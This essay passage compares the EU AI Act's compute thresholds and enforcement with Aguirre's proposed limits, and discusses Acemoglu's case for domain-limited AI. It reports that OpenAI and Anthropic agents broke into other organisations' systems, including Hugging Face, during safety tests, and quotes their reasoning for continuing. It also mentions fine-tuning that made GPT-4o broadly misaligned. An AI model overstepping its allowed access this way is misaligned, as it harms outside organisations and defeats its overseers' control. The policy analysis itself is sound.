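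The Act sets another threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, meaning that it could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can extend these duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable. A developer above the threshold can argue for an exemption on the grounds that its model is not among the most advanced, but promising safeguards does not exempt it.

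The two schemes treat GPT-4 differently. Aguirre rates it high only in generality, so his tiers would require nothing before its training. He separately proposes that companies operating in the United States register every training run above 10²⁵ operations. This would cover GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by an estimate he cites. In Europe, developers of models above the same threshold face the much heavier duties for systemic risk.

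### Large models that are still narrow

The Commission gives eight examples of models that used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the lower threshold, but are too narrow to count.

| What the model does | Does it meet the compute and output test? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes |
| Reads text aloud | Yes |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes |
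| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes |
| Generates sound effects, with some incoherent speech | Yes |
| Plays chess or video games | No, because of its output |
| Models weather or physical systems | No, because of its output |

The threshold of 10²³ operations gives the wrong answer for six of the eight cases, and the Commission corrects it by asking whether the model can do a wide range of tasks. A model below the threshold also counts if it is unusually versatile. Developers can therefore start with the threshold, but hard cases still depend on the vaguer definition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

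The chess example also conflicts with Aguirre's view of MuZero. A program that he calls highly general would be narrow in Brussels.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU is therefore supervising general models before many narrow systems with high-risk uses.

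The Commission's AI Office is responsible for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set, which asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

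The first serious test of these rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during safety tests. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission has not yet fined either company.

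The case may depend on the research exemption. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during tests, but argues that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the law would be weakest while developers are still finding out what a model can do.

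### What the lines miss

Training compute measures how much arithmetic went into training a model, regardless of whether the model learned chess or text from across the web. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy". It can also miss broad models that took little compute to train. When a developer distils a large model into a small one, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the large one. Aguirre would count it, which would close this gap but require developers to trace where their data came from.

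A model can also gain abilities after training. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves, although its training compute stayed the same. Aguirre's speed cap addresses part of this problem, because longer reasoning takes more operations, but it does not cover what a model can newly do when a company gives it access to the company's bank account.

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GPT-4, a third would be about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, several times what Olmo 3's pretraining used. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples, which would have taken a tiny fraction of that compute. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it chose the rule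 with the future in mind.

The Act works better for narrow products that run on general models. If a railway company builds a timetable assistant on Astra, OpenAI keeps its duties for the model, and the railway company may have separate duties for the product. Aguirre's liability rule would not treat the assistant as narrow, because he counts a system as narrow only if its developers designed and trained it specifically for its limited tasks. The railway company would have to show that the system was safe in some other way, perhaps by putting a conventional program around it.

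Aguirre's three-part rule does not rely on compute alone, but someone still has to decide how much of each property counts as high. He also concedes that greatly increasing one property tends to raise the others. A developer might build a very capable general adviser that is meant to be passive, then find that a customer can turn it into an agent in an afternoon.

### Rough lines that people revise

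Compute thresholds are still useful despite these faults. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Large training runs also require many specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, which makes cheating harder. A regulator can use the compute estimate to decide which models to examine, then look at what those models can do.

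A compute threshold can be less precise when the consequences of crossing it are milder. If a harmless model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, its developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ would stop a harmless model above it from being built. His cap therefore needs stronger evidence, although he would reply that allowing a dangerous model could be an irreversible mistake.

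Regulators can change their thresholds. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission raised its lower threshold from 10²² to 10²³. The draft had relied partly on small research models, which the Commission later judged unrepresentative. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold or add other measures, and Aguirre describes his caps as adjustable.

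It is less clear whether to raise or lower the thresholds. As more models pass 10²⁵ operations, a small office will want to raise the threshold to concentrate on the most advanced ones. But training also becomes more efficient, so a given dangerous ability needs less compute each year. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁷ operations now would need about 10²⁵ in five years. Raising the threshold to keep up with the leading models would end the supervision of older models that were still as dangerous as before.

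### Limiting models to one domain

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, would rather change what developers build. In an October 2026 essay for Social Europe, he argues that laboratories are producing "distorted intelligence" by repeatedly retraining one large model to score well on programming, legal work, mathematics and other tasks. He suspects that each round distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere. He cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Their written reasoning included the words, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He recommends building applications for clearly defined domains, with simple measures of success that are hard to cheat. He thinks a model used only for legal work should not cause broader problems.

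Acemoglu admits that nobody can be sure this diagnosis is right. Experiments by Betley and colleagues support part of it by showing that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. But they also weaken the case for his remedy, because he accepts that domain applications would realistically use some of a general model's abilities. Training such a model more heavily on legal work could cause the side effects he fears, and restricting its use would limit the damage only if the restriction worked.

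One argument against such limits draws on Acemoglu himself, who told Fortune (2026) in June that truly huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". He meant this as a reason to doubt optimistic forecasts, but if general systems can deliver those gains, confining AI to separate domains would mean giving up many of them. Aguirre accepts a similar loss in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, where he concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI. But he thinks people with good tools could still get almost everything they want, and could build more general systems later if they learned to do so safely.

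A domain limit also needs a definition of the domain. A lawyer's assistant may have to read medical records in an injury claim, accounts in a divorce and source code in a patent dispute, so a rule that excluded all knowledge of medicine, finance and programming would make it bad at its job. The rule could instead let it read all of these without giving it the means to prescribe drugs, move money or run programs.
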